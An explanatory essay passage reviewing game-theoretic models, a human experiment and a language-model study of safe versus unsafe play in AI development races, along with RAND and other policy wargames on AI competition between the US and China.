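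### When the government moves first

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) models a regulator and AI companies as players in a Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a move and the follower sees it and chooses its best reply.

Moving first can help a government even if it does nothing differently. Suppose a lab gains 4 by secretly exceeding a speed limit but loses 6 if inspectors catch it. The government loses 1 by inspecting. When the lab exceeds the limit, the government loses another 2 if inspectors are there to contain the violation, and 10 if they are not.

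If the government and the lab choose at the same time, neither can stick to one choice. A government that was sure of the lab's compliance would stop inspecting, and the lab would then race. In equilibrium, the government inspects 40% of the time and the lab races one time in eight, which gives the government an average loss of 1.25. If the government instead commits in advance to inspecting 40% of the time, the lab gains nothing by racing, and a slightly higher rate would give it a definite reason to comply. The government's average loss falls to about 0.4, although it inspects no more often than before. This works only if the lab believes the commitment, which it may doubt because a government that sees the lab complying will be tempted to skip inspections.

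The framework also allows labs to move first and the regulator to respond. A lab that launches a product and signs up millions of customers before any rule exists makes it harder for the government to impose a strict rule. If the lab foresees this, it has a reason to launch early.

*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) describes a game in which two regulators set requirements and a model builder then produces the best-performing model those requirements allow. A company that behaves this way will put the most effort into whatever the rules don't cover, such as speed, which the White House Accord leaves out.

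To analyze a race between states, an analyst would first have to find the labs' best response to each possible rule, and then the rule each government prefers given the other government's rule. A government can choose restraint for its country only if some rule available to it makes restraint the labs' best response.

### A race in which players copy success

In evolutionary game theory, players follow simple strategies without having to calculate best replies. From time to time, a player compares its results with another's and tends to copy the strategy that did better. Han and colleagues applied this idea to AI in 2019.

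In each round of their game, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and advances the developer at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and advances it at a higher speed, s. The developers share a small benefit, b, in each round, and the first to complete the required number of steps, W, wins a large prize, B. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, and one that works unsafely half the time runs half that risk. Outsiders may also discover unsafe work, in which case the developer loses its benefit for that round.

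In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers get half of it each. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but they finish s times as fast and keep the prize with probability 1 − p. Both therefore do better by working safely when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe work needs a higher risk than this to spread by imitation. In a population divided equally between the two strategies, a safe developer wins half a prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe one and half a prize against another unsafe one. Safe work spreads if ½ is greater than 1½ × s(1 − p), or

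p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and the effect of regulation depends on where the risk lies.

| Risk of a setback | Better for the developers | What spreads | Effect of requiring safe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Harmful, because it delays the benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work | Helpful |
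| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | None |

An equilibrium analysis of the same payoffs would give a different threshold, because safe work is the best reply to safe work once p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. Between 67% and 78%, mutual safety is an equilibrium, but a population that begins evenly divided will still move towards unsafe work.

In a long race, the prize is so distant that the benefits of each round matter more, and developers may be more cautious than is best for them. Han and colleagues use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If outsiders discover unsafe work half the time, the model's payoffs favour the spread of safe work at any level of risk. But when the risk, p, is below one third, developers would earn more on average if they all worked unsafely, so regulators would do better to encourage some risk-taking.

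Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes simulations in which developers always punished risk-takers, which slowed the risk-takers and, to some extent, the developers punishing them. The punishment stifled useful innovation when the gain from speed outweighed the risk. Han proposes letting developers choose between working independently and signing a binding safety agreement, with sanctions only for those who sign and then break it. The White House Accord has no such sanctions.

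How common unsafe work becomes also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, compared a population in which everyone competes with everyone, a grid in which each developer has four rivals, and networks in which a few developers have far more rivals than the rest. The grid made almost no difference, but unsafe work became less common on the unequal networks under almost all conditions. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on the few developers with the most rivals.

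These results use the developers' average payoff as the measure of welfare, so they cannot show that regulation would be harmful when the public bears the risk. Imitation also requires many developers and repeated races, but only a handful of labs compete at the frontier, and nobody could learn from a race that ended in extinction. The model is better suited to ordinary safety practices, which companies can copy from one another year after year.

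### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested a version of this game on people. Of the 471 participants recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding paid research volunteers, 340 completed the experiment. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more. Participants played in anonymous pairs, with each player representing a company in a race for "technological supremacy".

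In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 unit (two pence) each, and two unsafe players earned 2 units each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

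The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Suppose each player plays either safe or unsafe throughout. Two safe players can expect 59 units each. If one plays safe and the other unsafe, the safe player expects 5.4 and the unsafe player expects 121.6(1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. Two unsafe players expect 68(1 − p) each. If p is below about 0.515, 121.6(1 − p) is greater than 59, so mutual unsafe play is the only equilibrium. From there up to about 0.921, where 68(1 − p) falls to 5.4, mutual safe play and mutual unsafe play are both stable. Above that, only mutual safe play is stable.

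| Maximum risk | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Stable outcomes | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Both unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Both safe; both unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Both safe; both unsafe | 56% |

As predicted, people played unsafe more often at a 10% risk than at 60% or 90%, which lie in the same band. But even at 10%, where only unsafe play is stable, they chose safe more than a third of the time. They were also no safer at 90% than at 60%, even though, by the formula for coordination games, a player at 60% should play safe only if at least 68% confident that the other will, while at 90% a confidence of 3% is enough.

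Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play safer at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis. They added the 10% group later.

The experiment's best-known result comes from exploratory analyses done after these predictions failed. The opponent's previous move influenced players most. If it was unsafe, the odds that the player would make an unsafe move in the next round more than doubled, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

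Players who were behind chose unsafe more often, apparently to catch up. After a round in which both had played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. But this effect was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' opening moves. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate was reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. Falling behind therefore seems to lead careful players to take risks, but it doesn't explain most of the unsafe play.

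Since players respond to each other, Domingos and Han also consider two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always playing safe is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can play unsafe once, then safe, and win by half a step with little risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and copy. A player who does this against an unsafe opponent stays half a step behind. In the model, a player in that position cannot suffer a setback, but coming second would not protect anyone in a real catastrophe.

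With strong imitation, this richer model predicts unsafe play about 99% of the time at 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People showed no such collapse. Domingos and Han bring the model closer to the data by making imitation much weaker. In their formula, a player with payoff f copies another with payoff g with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(g − f))).

At the best-fitting value of β, 0.01, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earned 50 units more. The model therefore fits partly because payoffs have little influence on what its players do.

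### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was lower for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%), about the same for GPT-5.4-nano (54%), and higher for Google's three Gemini models (73% to 83%).

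The people and the language models differed more in their sequences of moves than in their averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two. Claude Opus 5 also responded to risk much more sharply than people did, playing unsafe on essentially every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it was nearly useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's.

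Instructions influenced the models far more than appetite for risk influenced people. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very bold raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models tested.

A model may also make a move that looks sensible without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its moves sometimes changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters.

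The study also included races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players for either model. This is only weak evidence against the claim that more competitors mean more danger, because the study included few of these races and adding players also changed the payoffs.

Kreps hoped that similar AI simulations would give rival governments shared expectations. If two governments relied on models as different as these, each could instead form a confident but mistaken picture of the other.

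### What experts do in simulated crises

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that puts policy experts in an invented crisis. Participants advise the American president in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

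The participants' advice depended on two judgements that the models treat as fixed inputs. Those who thought the first AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. All of them had the same briefing and the same job, so "the American payoff" may depend on who takes part in the decision. They also had to judge technical claims that the government could do little to check.

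According to Girven's description of the programme, RAND has run 52 two-hour sessions of such exercises across nine scenarios. Participants played for a combined total of more than 1,400 hours, which implies about 13 people per session.

In Two Moonshots, the Chinese programme is scripted, so nobody representing Beijing can respond to the advice. The exercise can show what American experts might recommend, but not whether two countries would settle into an equilibrium. Other exercises have opposing teams. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI competition, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

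That escalation resulted partly from the moderator's judgement. The players chose the export ban, but the moderator decided how it affected the odds of war. A different moderator could have told them that the ban had brought China to the negotiating table.

### From £2 to a superpower

The Prolific volunteers made real decisions, but only about very small sums. The experts discussed enormous stakes and lost nothing if their advice was bad. Neither group had the advisers, intelligence reports and months to think that a president or chief executive has. Leaders may also be unusually ambitious, since they competed for their jobs. Higher stakes might make them more careful than the volunteers, or more desperate when they fall behind, and the experiment cannot show which.

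The volunteers also couldn't talk to each other, whereas real rivals can negotiate, invite inspectors or, as some labs have done, publicly ask for a common pace. We can therefore infer almost nothing about governments or labs from the actual rate of unsafe play, 56% or 64%.

The tendency to copy a rival's last move is more likely to carry over. Domingos and Han point out that people also do this in many other repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. If leaders do the same, one side's restraint could encourage the other's, but only if the other side can see it. A false report that a rival had sped up could also start a race that neither side wanted.

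Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments. These could also usefully include a setback that ruins both players, so that coming second would no longer be safe. The original design also leaves out some intermediate risks. For players who never change course, the race is a deadlock at a maximum risk of 10%, because both earn more by playing unsafe, and a coordination game at the two higher risks. At a maximum of 30%, which no group played, it would have been a prisoner's dilemma, the game at the centre of the argument for racing.
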